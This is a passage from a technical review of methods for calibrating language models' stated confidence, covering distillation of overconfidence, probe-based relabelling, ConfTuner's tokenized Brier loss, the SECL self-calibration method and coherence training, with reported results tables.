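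The student behaved the same way on unfamiliar questions. On all four test sets, its confidence correlated more strongly with the source's confidence than with the probe's prediction. For the tenth of EntityQuestions with the lowest predictions, the probe's predicted chance of a right answer averaged 1.3%, but the student's stated confidence was still 63%.

### Answer consistency carries its own overconfidence

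A training label can be derived from a model's answers rather than from the confidence it states. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on labels based on answer consistency. For each question, they sampled ten answers, calculated the most common answer's share, and looked up how often answers with that share were right. They used this accuracy as the confidence label. The correction could be large. For example, they say that eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35% on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions.

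To measure the correction's effect, they also trained models on the raw share of matching answers, so eight matching answers out of ten gave a label of 80%. The table below compares the two kinds of label. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and "all three" means the model trained on questions from all three sets.

| Test questions | Training questions | ECE before training | ECE, raw consistency | ECE, corrected | AUROC, raw consistency | AUROC, corrected |
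|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | All three | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | All three | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | All three | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Training on raw consistency, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree, cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 40 to 50%, so this share was a better label than the confidence the model would have stated. But the model often repeated the same wrong answer, so the share overstated its accuracy too. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that training passed this overconfidence on to the models' stated confidence.

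The correction removed most of the remaining error and left AUROC about the same. This is as expected, because it assigns the same new probability to all questions with the same agreement among samples and largely preserves the order of the agreement levels. The model's own samples were enough to rank the questions by difficulty, but the answer key was needed to turn that ranking into accurate probabilities.

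The errors in this table are larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of questions. All ten samples agreed on so many questions that Steyvers and colleagues discarded many of them from both the training and test data, which lowered the models' accuracy. The comparison between raw and corrected labels still holds because both kinds of model were tested on the same questions.

The same study also shows that random errors in the labels do little damage. In the main experiments, Steyvers and colleagues shifted each corrected label by a random amount of up to five points in either direction. Without this noise, overall ECE was 0.05 instead of 0.04, and AUROC was 0.77 instead of 0.76. On TriviaQA, however, the model trained with noise wrote 81 different confidence values, while the one trained without it wrote only 12. This is consistent with a model copying the spread of its labels as well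 as their average.

### Overconfident teachers in distillation

Distillation is a similar case that uses token probabilities. Developers often train a small student model to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each possible answer, so the student is trained directly on the teacher's confidence.

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach a model with 86 million parameters to solve algebra problems with five answer choices. They measured confidence as the probability of the most likely choice. The teacher averaged 74.5% confidence but got only 44.7% of the problems right. The student ended up with 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, a gap of about 21 points, even though its training also included the right answers, which made up 30% of the loss.

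That gap alone doesn't prove that the student got its overconfidence from the teacher, because small models can become overconfident for other reasons. Brown and Russell also trained a student on the predictions of a probe that read the teacher's activations. The probe was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. Its student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of only 6 points.

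A cleaner test changes the teacher's confidence without changing its answers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. They divided the teacher's raw scores by 1.5 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps the classes in the same order. They then measured the part of ECE that comes from overconfidence, in percentage points.

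| Pair of image classifiers | Teacher, original | Teacher, softened | Student of original | Student of softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 |

Softening the teacher's probabilities removed about half of the student's overconfidence in one teacher-student pair and three quarters in the other. Nothing else had changed, so the teacher's original probabilities must have caused that part of the overconfidence. The ShuffleNetV1 student was still much more overconfident than its softened teacher, so it did not inherit all of its overconfidence.

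A student can also be better or worse calibrated than its teacher. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that training image classifiers on blends of several images partly corrected the overconfidence of an accurate teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a weaker student fails in situations the teacher would have handled, so confidence that suits the teacher is too high for the student. It adds that almost no one has tested whether calibration carries over to smaller models that act in many steps.

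Xi and colleagues' control shows a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of math problems very different from the trivia the student was trained on. The student trained on unchanged confidence numbers got 89.7% right, against 94.4% for the source. Its ECE was 0.081, compared with 0.045 for the source, although the source's figure covers only the 70% of its responses that had a readable confidence number. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that both models stated about 98 or 99% confidence on average.

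### When the teacher has seen the answer

Even a well-calibrated teacher can produce an overconfident student if the teacher has information that the student lacks. In some recent methods, the same model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a worked solution or feedback, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems on its own and 95% when it sees the solution. A stated confidence of 95% is then right for the teacher but 35 points too high for a student that copies it.

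*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) analyses this case mathematically. The student can't see the teacher's extra material, so under squared error its best prediction of the teacher's chance of success is an average over all the material the teacher might have seen. If that material were a random sample, the average would equal the student's own chance of success. But developers choose solutions and feedback because they help, which pushes the average above that.

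Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training on two models, using two kinds of task and two training methods. Stated confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed every time. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%, while the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. These results only partly support their claim that the training makes overconfidence worse.

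The rise in confidence can still make it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, because confidence levels near 100% leave little room for differences. On tasks that used software tools, the chance that a right answer from Qwen3-8B had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085 with one method. The same method raised that chance from 0.351 to 0.503 for the other model, Olmo-3-7B.

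### What filtering and averaging can repair

Filtering can fix the format of the confidence reports. On MATH-500, the source model often wrote its score in a format the researchers' program could not read. The student trained on filtered traces with unchanged numbers gave a readable score in 99.6% of its responses. Filtering can also remove traces whose wording contradicts the number.

A filter for consistent wording doesn't check whether the answer is right, so "definitely Sydney, 95%" passes as easily as "definitely Canberra, 95%". In Xi and colleagues' main experiment with Qwen3-14B, the filter barely changed the mix of likely and unlikely answers. The probe's average prediction was 0.722 for a random sample of the traces before filtering and 0.723 for those that passed.

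With Ministral 3 8B, the same filter raised the average from 0.636 to 0.672. When this model was unsure, it tended to reason at length and give several conflicting confidence numbers, and the filter rejects such traces. Only about 19% of the traces with a probe prediction below 0.2 passed. Filtering for tidy reports can therefore discard many of the examples that could teach a student model to express doubt.

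Keeping only the traces with right answers requires an answer key, but it doesn't correct the stated probabilities. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states an average confidence of 92% for its right answers and 87% for its wrong ones, or 90% overall. If the developer discards the traces with wrong answers, the remaining traces average 92%, and a model trained on them learns to be slightly more confident than the original.

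Averaging several confidence reports reduces scatter, as the derivation predicts. Xi and colleagues measured this on a student model they had trained on corrected numbers, averaging its confidence over responses that gave the same answer to the same question. Averaging eight responses instead of using one lowered the Brier score from 0.0886 to 0.0755, while ECE stayed between 0.033 and 0.036.

Subtracting 30 points from every number would correct the source that reports 85, 90, 90 and 95, but a developer can find that amount only by checking how many of the answers were right.

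## Which corrected numbers make good training labels?

When correcting a model's stated probabilities, less accurate estimates of how often the model is right can make better training labels than more accurate ones. Xi and colleagues compared several sources of corrected numbers, and a less accurate source produced the better-calibrated student model, probably because its numbers were easier for the student to learn.

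### How relabelling works

The relabelling method of Xi and colleagues has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers each training question 20 times, stating a probability each time.
2. **Compute a better number.** A probe reads the model's activations just before the answer and predicts the chance that the answer is right.
3. **Overwrite.** A program replaces the stated number with the probe's prediction. It also replaces any number in the reasoning that stands next to a word such as "confident" or "sure". The answer and all other text stay the same.
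4. **Filter.** As in the control with unchanged numbers, a second model checks that the wording fits the number. It rejects a response in which "definitely true" now stands next to 35.
5. **Fine-tune.** A base model from the same family learns to reproduce the relabelled responses, token by token.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B's answer is that it was probably York, with a confidence of 85% given once in the reasoning and once at the end. The probe estimates about a 66% chance that York is right, so the program changes both numbers to 66. The right answer is Glasgow, but "York" stays in the training text.

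Wrong answers are useful in training because they supply most of the low labels. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested training without them. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli labelled each question by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained the model only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Most of these were labelled 95%, and training on them lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509.

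When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. This result comes from a single unplanned training run on one model. A control with the labels shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, but the wrong answers were probably not the cause, because it fell to 49.6% in the run without them.

The corrected number takes up only a few tokens of a long response, so it has little influence on the training loss. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues gave these tokens three times the normal weight. Without the extra weight, the student's out-of-domain ECE was 0.129 instead of 0.113.

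### Four sources of labels

**The outcome of each answer** gives a label of 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. These labels are correct on average, but training a model to imitate them can make it poorly calibrated. Suppose the model gets 60% of some kind of question right and can't tell which answers are wrong. Fine-tuned on outcomes as text, it learns to write "100" for 60% of its answers and "0" for the rest. Its average stated probability then matches its accuracy, but the answers marked 100 and those marked 0 are both right 60% of the time, so its ECE on these questions is 0.48.

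**Empirical accuracy** is the share of right answers among several samples for the same question. It is usually less extreme than a single outcome, but noisy. If the true rate is 60%, the share among ten samples has a standard deviation of about 15 points. It also gives every answer to a question the same label, whether right or wrong.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used this label to train Llama 3.2 3B in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They had the model solve each training problem in GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, ten times. They then fine-tuned it with the loss computed only on the confidence statement, not on the reasoning or the answer.

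| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.506 | 0.813 |
| MATH-500 | 0.473 | 0.178 | 0.496 | 0.630 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.225 | 0.065 | 0.539 | 0.726 |

A control in the same study shows why ECE alone is weak evidence for a label. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, ECE on GSM8K still fell from 0.207 to roughly 0.11, only about 0.05 worse than with the correct labels. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on matching labels to problems. A model can lower its ECE just by stating lower numbers. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned which problems it tends to get wrong.

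*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) reports that training on confidence labels transfers among reasoning tasks, but that no single calibration works for all kinds of task.

Answer consistency, the agreement among a model's sampled answers, needs no answer key, but Steyvers and colleagues found that models trained on it copy its overconfidence. It can also be too low. In tests by Xi and colleagues, the probe's prediction was far above the agreement among samples on 13% of the TriviaQA questions. On those questions, agreement was 38 points below the model's actual accuracy.

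**A probe score** can serve as the label. The probe learns from outcomes too, but it gives similar predictions to answers with similar activations, which smooths out the zeros and ones. Because the probe mainly shows which questions the model can answer, Xi and colleagues also tried labeling each response with the probe's average prediction across all 20 responses to the same question.

### ConfTuner's loss

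Imitating outcomes fails because the student reproduces the spread of the labels. ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the same outcomes but changes the loss. The model writes an answer, and the method reads the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each confidence token $i$ from 0 to 100, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. Write $c_i$ for the confidence that the token states, such as 0.67 for "67". If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

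$$L=\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-y)^2.$$

Each term is the squared error from writing token $i$, weighted by the probability that the model writes that token. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score.

If the answer has a chance $\eta$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[L]=\eta(1-\eta)+\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-\eta)^2.$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model can't change the first term. The second term is an average of squared distances from $\eta$, so it is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the token nearest to $\eta$. For a chance of 0.667, that token is "67". In the example with 60% accuracy, always writing "60" has an expected loss of 0.24, while writing "100" for 60% of the answers and "0" for the rest has an expected loss of 0.48. Under ordinary fine-tuning on outcomes, the second strategy would have been the best.

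The proof concerns the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response per question. Average ECE across five test sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA itself, Qwen's ECE was still 0.421. Qwen used a coarser scale from 0 to 9, but rounding to that scale can add at most about 0.06 to the ECE, so most of the remaining error must have another cause.

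The choice of training questions also matters. Training Llama on GSM8K instead improved its ECE on math from 0.128 to 0.075, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041.

### The comparison on Qwen3-14B

Xi and colleagues trained students on all these kinds of labels, using TriviaQA questions. The out-of-domain figures below are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA Verified.

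| Source of the labels | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Brier score, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Answer consistency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Outcomes, with ConfTuner's loss | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe, each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
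| Probe, average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Every source of corrected numbers cut out-of-domain ECE by more than half, while the student trained on unchanged numbers stayed at 0.522. The probe labels gave the lowest ECE. ConfTuner was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on out-of-domain questions, and it had the best Brier score on them.

The comparison between ConfTuner and the probe is not quite fair, because the starting model and training method differed as well as the labels. The relabelled students started from the base model, and the researchers updated all of their weights. For ConfTuner, they started from the finished reasoning model and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). When they started a student from that same finished model and trained it on the probe's labels for each response, its out-of-domain ECE was 0.135, slightly worse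 than ConfTuner's 0.125. Its Brier score, 0.154, was also worse. The starting model may therefore explain as much of the probe's lead in out-of-domain ECE as the labels do. One drawback of ConfTuner is that it corrects only the final number, which can then contradict a number in the reasoning.

ConfTuner and relabelling both used graded responses to the same 10,000 questions and fitted the outcomes with a proper scoring rule: squared error for ConfTuner and logarithmic loss for the relabelling probe. ConfTuner trains the model directly with its rule, while relabelling fits the probe and then trains a student to imitate it. The imitation loses some accuracy. The probe had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.062 when applied directly to the original model's answers, lower than any of the students'.

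The probe labels also did best with Ministral 3 8B, but the order of the others changed. Out-of-domain ECE was 0.251 with empirical accuracy, 0.169 with answer consistency, 0.140 with the probe and 0.089 with the probe's average for the question. Averaging helped Ministral more than Qwen, probably because its labels for single responses differed more from the average, by 7.7 points compared with 2.5 for Qwen.

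Empirical accuracy did even worse as a training label when Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The student trained on empirical accuracy had an ECE of 0.109, worse than the untrained model's 0.085, although its AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.783. The student trained on probe scores had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.854.

### Why a less accurate label can teach better

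Empirical accuracy trained the worse student even though it was a much more accurate label than the probe's average. To test whether it was too noisy, Xi and colleagues split the 20 samples for each training question into two halves. They computed a label from the first half and compared it with the accuracy in the second, removing the error due to chance in the second half. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the typical error was 7.7 points for empirical accuracy and 18.7 for the probe's average. On MMLU, the errors were 6.6 and 25.5 points.

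Their explanation is that a student can learn only the part of a label that it can predict from what it knows. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of two minor footballers whose names seem equally unfamiliar to it, and it happens to always get the first right and the second wrong. Empirical accuracy correctly labels them 100% and 0%, while a probe that can't tell the two cases apart labels both 50%, an error of 50 points each time. But if the next obscure footballer is equally likely to be either kind, 50% is the right confidence to state. The student can memorize the 100% and 0% labels, but this doesn't help it with a new name.

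With squared error and an unlimited supply of questions, the exact labels would do no harm, because the best prediction for such questions would still be the average label, 50%. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, however, the student learns to write "100" for some of these questions and "0" for others, although it can't predict which questions have which label. The same happens when it is trained on outcomes.

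Cacioli's results look like an example of this. Gemma was either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions, so most labels were 95% or 5%. The trained model gave one of these two numbers for 992 of 1,000 test questions. The answers it marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. It could tell easy questions from hard ones to some extent, but its numbers were far too extreme. In the MMLU experiment, too, the student trained on empirical accuracy was less stable when it answered the same prompt repeatedly. Its stated confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 9 for the student trained on probe scores.

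#### Separating the ranking from the values

Probe scores rank the training responses differently than empirical accuracy does, and their values are less extreme. For example, 57.5% of the training questions had an empirical accuracy of at least 95%, but only 41.6% had an average probe score that high.

To find out which difference mattered, Xi and colleagues built two sets of hybrid labels. For the first, they ranked the responses by empirical accuracy, then assigned the probe scores in that order, with the highest score going to the top-ranked response. For the second, they ranked the responses by probe score and assigned the empirical accuracies in the same way.

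| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Using the probe's less extreme values halved the error on TriviaQA but didn't help on unfamiliar questions. Using only the probe's ranking gave about 70% of the out-of-domain improvement. This fits the explanation, because changing the values while keeping their order can't make a label easier to predict.

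Questions that the model almost never gets right made up 56% of the out-of-domain questions but accounted for 92% of the improvement in Brier score from ordering the same label values by the probe's ranking instead of by empirical accuracy. On these questions, the student trained on empirical accuracy stated an average probability of 29% and the student trained on the probe's ranking stated 18%, while accuracy was below 1%. This is further evidence against noise as the cause, because the noise in empirical accuracy is largest for questions the model gets right about half the time.

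The first student had trouble even with questions it had trained on. Of 1,000 such questions, 104 had an empirical accuracy below 5%. On those 104, its stated confidence differed from its own label by 27 points on average, compared with 14 points for the students trained on the probe's ranking. So the first student had not fully learned its low labels, and its problem was not just a failure to generalize.

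A similar pattern appeared with answer consistency. One student was trained to state the agreement among sampled answers. On the 20% of TriviaQA test questions where this agreement score differed most from the probe's prediction, the student's stated probabilities were on average 41.5 points from the agreement score but only 12.6 points from the probe's prediction, which was not used in its training labels. The student seems to have learned the part of the agreement score that the activations also encode.

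Xi and colleagues consider these results consistent with their explanation but not proof of it. They ran the hybrid test only on Qwen. The students started from the base model, while the probe used the activations of the finished model, so the explanation depends on both models encoding their chance of being right in a similar way.

### Probe labels in larger models

A second study, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026), independently used probe scores as training labels for eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%, although probes on seven of the eight separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. Cacioli fine-tuned the models with LoRA to state the probe's score.

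For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination, so some models discriminated better than the probe that had labelled their data. Results were similar across six random seeds, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, reaching an AUROC of 0.836 ± 0.011. At 70 billion parameters, the method needed two training stages and closed only 66% of the gap between the original confidence and the probe. Even this result was measured from the model's probabilities over the confidence tokens, not from the number it writes.

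The study's reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after a further correction, fitted to the outcomes once training was over, so it doesn't show that the models themselves state accurate probabilities. The study does suggest that models of sizes that Xi and colleagues did not test can learn to report a probe's ranking.

Cacioli also looked for where the training had its effect by copying activations between models. Copying them at the position where the model writes its confidence transferred most of the change in stated confidence and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Copying them from the middle of the question had no such effect. Cacioli concludes that the original models had the information but did not pass it on to the position where they write the number.

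### What each kind of label costs

| Labels | Answers to grade | Samples per question | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, with ConfTuner's loss | One per question | 1 | Weights |
| Empirical accuracy | Every sample | 10 to 20 | Text and fine-tuning |
| Answer consistency | None | 10 to 20 | Text and fine-tuning |
| Probe score | One per question, to fit the probe | 1, or 20 for the average | Activations |

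Empirical accuracy needs the most grading. Sampling 20 answers to each of 15,000 questions produces 300,000 answers to check, while the probe for Qwen needed about 10,000. Xi and colleagues used another language model as the grader, and a human review of a sample of 199 judgments found 198 correct, so grading short factual answers can take little human work. Essays and advice may have no clear right answer, and without one, outcomes, empirical accuracy and probes can't supply labels.

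Training with ConfTuner took Li and colleagues 4 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 26 and 120 minutes for two earlier methods that needed 10 and 100 samples per question. But ConfTuner's loss requires the model's probabilities for the confidence tokens and a way to train on them, which ordinary fine-tuning services don't offer.

Using a probe requires access to activations and a choice of which layer to read. Xi and colleagues searched 1,760 configurations for Qwen, but the exact choice made only a moderate difference. Among the 40 that did about equally well on TriviaQA, the worst had an ECE of 0.164 on NQ-open, compared with 0.436 for the original stated probability. Once the student is trained, users need neither the probe nor the activations.

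A developer who can see only a model's text output can train a different model to judge its answers. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence for answers written by GPT-4o. Averaged over five test sets, Llama's confidences had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own. Llama's confidences were better calibrated, but only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

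## Can a model calibrate itself without an answer key?

A model's calibration can sometimes be improved without an answer key by training its stated probability towards another of the model's own signals. This works only if that signal is closer to the truth than the probability the model already states, and checking this requires graded answers.

### What the teaching signal must add

Suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart, answers them correctly with probability $p$, and states confidence $c$ for all of them. Another signal, such as P(True), varies from answer to answer and averages $m$. As with copied reports, a model that trains on this signal with squared error learns to state the average, $m$. Its expected Brier score improves only if $m$ is closer to $p$ than $c$ is.

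Suppose the model is right 60% of the time ($p$) but states 90% ($c$), which gives a Brier score of 0.33. A signal that averages 70% ($m$) lowers the score to 0.25, but one that averages 95% raises it to 0.36. The model has access to $c$ and $m$ but not to $p$, so it can't tell whether the signal will lower or raise its score.

If only the overall scale of a model's confidence is off, a simple signal may be enough to correct it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that some label-free methods align a model's scores with those of a reference model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models that repeatedly train on their own outputs. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, a temperature correction fitted before the first round left an ECE of 0.225 by the fifth. Choosing a new temperature without labels, by matching entropy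 (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability), gave 0.075, the same as refitting it on labels. But such a correction rescales all the scores together, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. That requires a signal that differs between them.

### SECL and the model's own verdict

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses P(True) as the teaching signal. The method, SECL, assumes that models judge answers better than they produce them. The paper cites a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that a model's error rate in generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying answers as valid. However, a stated probability is also a judgment of an answer, so the theorem doesn't imply that P(True) will be the better of the two, and this has to be tested for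 each model.

P(True) has a known weakness, which is that models tend to call any proposed answer true. SECL therefore asks about rival answers too: the other options on a multiple-choice question, or four alternatives that the model makes up. For an answer $a$ with rivals $d_1,\dots,d_K$, the teaching signal is

$$t(a)=\frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{P(a)^{1/\tau}+\sum_{k}P(d_k)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $P$ is the P(True) of each answer and $\tau$ controls how much the differences count. With $\tau=1$, an answer with a P(True) of 90% scores 82% if four rivals get 5% each, but only 22% if they get 80% each. For Llama 3.2 3B, comparing rivals in this way cut the ECE of P(True) from 0.161 to 0.065.

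SECL trains the model while it answers a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA, in that order. When a detector finds a shift in the entropy of the model's outputs, which may mean that a new kind of question has arrived, SECL trains on the next 50 questions. For each one, the original model, without the updates, computes the teaching signal. If the stated confidence differs from this signal by more than one step on a ten-step scale, a small LoRA update moves it towards the signal. Each update aims to close half of the gap, and SECL treats any gap above 15 points as 15. The updates accumulate over the stream.

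Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The detector selected between 6% and 26% of the questions for training.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, teaching signal | ECE, after SECL | AUROC, stated | AUROC, teaching signal | AUROC, after SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
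| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

SECL reduced ECE by 56 to 78% and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also required less computation than calculating the teaching signal for every question.

### How the student outperforms its teacher

After training, all four models had a lower ECE than the signal they had learned from. Hedna and colleagues take this as evidence that the models generalize beyond the questions they trained on, but averaging can produce the same result. Suppose the training signal assigns 40% to half of the answers, of which 50% are right, and 80% to the other half, of which 70% are right. Its ECE is 0.10. A model that can't distinguish the two halves learns to state 60% for every answer. This lowers ECE to 0, but users can no longer use the stated probabilities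 to see which answers are more likely to be right.

The other measures fit this explanation. AUROC was lower than the teaching signal's for all four models, and lower than before training for three. The Brier score was better than that of the original stated numbers for all four models, but worse than the teaching signal's for three. For Gemma and Phi, it was also worse than the score from always stating the model's overall accuracy (0.254 against 0.250 for Gemma, and 0.251 against 0.223 for Phi).

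Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA is the clearest case. The teaching signal separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.818. SECL made the model less confident and cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.068. But the stated confidence still failed to separate right from wrong answers, as its AUROC rose only from 0.301 to 0.454, which is below chance.

Pooling the four sets of questions also makes the results look better. Gemma's ECE after training was 0.056 over the whole stream, but 0.356 on GSM8K, 0.054 on MMLU, 0.144 on ARC-Challenge and 0.210 on TruthfulQA. It got only 18% of the GSM8K problems right and was badly overconfident on them, but underconfidence elsewhere offset this in the pooled figure. The average of the four ECEs fell from 0.273 before training to 0.191 after, a cut of 30%, compared with 78% for the pooled ECE. By the same calculation, the cuts are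 60% for the smaller Llama model, 53% for the larger one and 31% for Phi.

The small steps also help calibration. When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B directly towards the teaching signal, without halving or capping the gap, its ECE was 0.085, compared with 0.052 with the smaller steps and 0.065 for the signal itself. With a cap, a teaching value that is wildly off has no more influence on the model than one that is 15 points away.

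The gains were less stable than the main results suggest. With the four sets in reverse order, ECE fell by 16 to 60%, and the larger Llama model's Brier score got worse. With twice as many questions, Phi's ECE rose from 0.192 to 0.259.

### Where the answer key comes back in

SECL updates a model without graded answers, but its setup used them. Hedna and colleagues chose $\tau$ for each model from preliminary runs, and the chosen value always had the lowest ECE of those they tested. Computing ECE requires knowing which answers are right. The choice matters because, for Llama 3.2 3B, the teaching signal had an ECE of 0.065 at $\tau=0.7$ but 0.169 at $\tau=1.5$, about the same as the ECE of the stated confidence it was meant to correct.

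The four models were also selected because the teaching signal was better calibrated than the stated confidence in each. In a fifth model, Qwen2.5 3B, the teaching signal's best ECE was 0.257, worse than the 0.247 for the stated confidence. A developer without graded answers could not have known that Qwen differed from the other four in this way.

How well P(True) works also depends heavily on the kind of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared P(True), prompted without rival answers, with average token probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for its token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.667 and 0.593. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.494, no better than guessing, while token probabilities scored 0.614. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, and a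 model that gives a misconception as its answer is likely to rate it as true when asked to check it.

Hedna and colleagues also tried answer consistency as the teacher, with ten samples per question. Llama's ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They conclude that the model inherited its teacher's overconfidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement among the samples had an ECE of only 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.728, while the trained model's AUROC was 0.443. Even a model that gave every answer 95%, the highest value SECL's scale allows, would have had an ECE of only 0.386. Training on answer consistency lowered ECE in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues, so the failure reflects this procedure more than answer consistency in general.

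### Training for coherence

Another way to train a model without an answer key is to teach it to give coherent probabilities, meaning probabilities that obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several answers must be right, their probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the probability of "A or B" has to equal the probability of A plus the probability of B.

If a model bets according to incoherent probabilities, someone can make a guaranteed profit from it. Suppose a model gives Canberra an 80% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 60%. It will pay 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if Canberra is the capital, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on Sydney. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.40 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 40 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar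 (2026) measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit, which can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. They found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

Removing incoherence can reduce overconfidence. A model might give Sydney a 95% chance of being Australia's capital and, when asked separately, give Canberra 90%. Rescaling the two to add up to 100% lowers Sydney to 51%. The conflict between the two numbers was a sign that the model was unsure. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested seven frontier models, found that persistent incoherence on a question signaled error.

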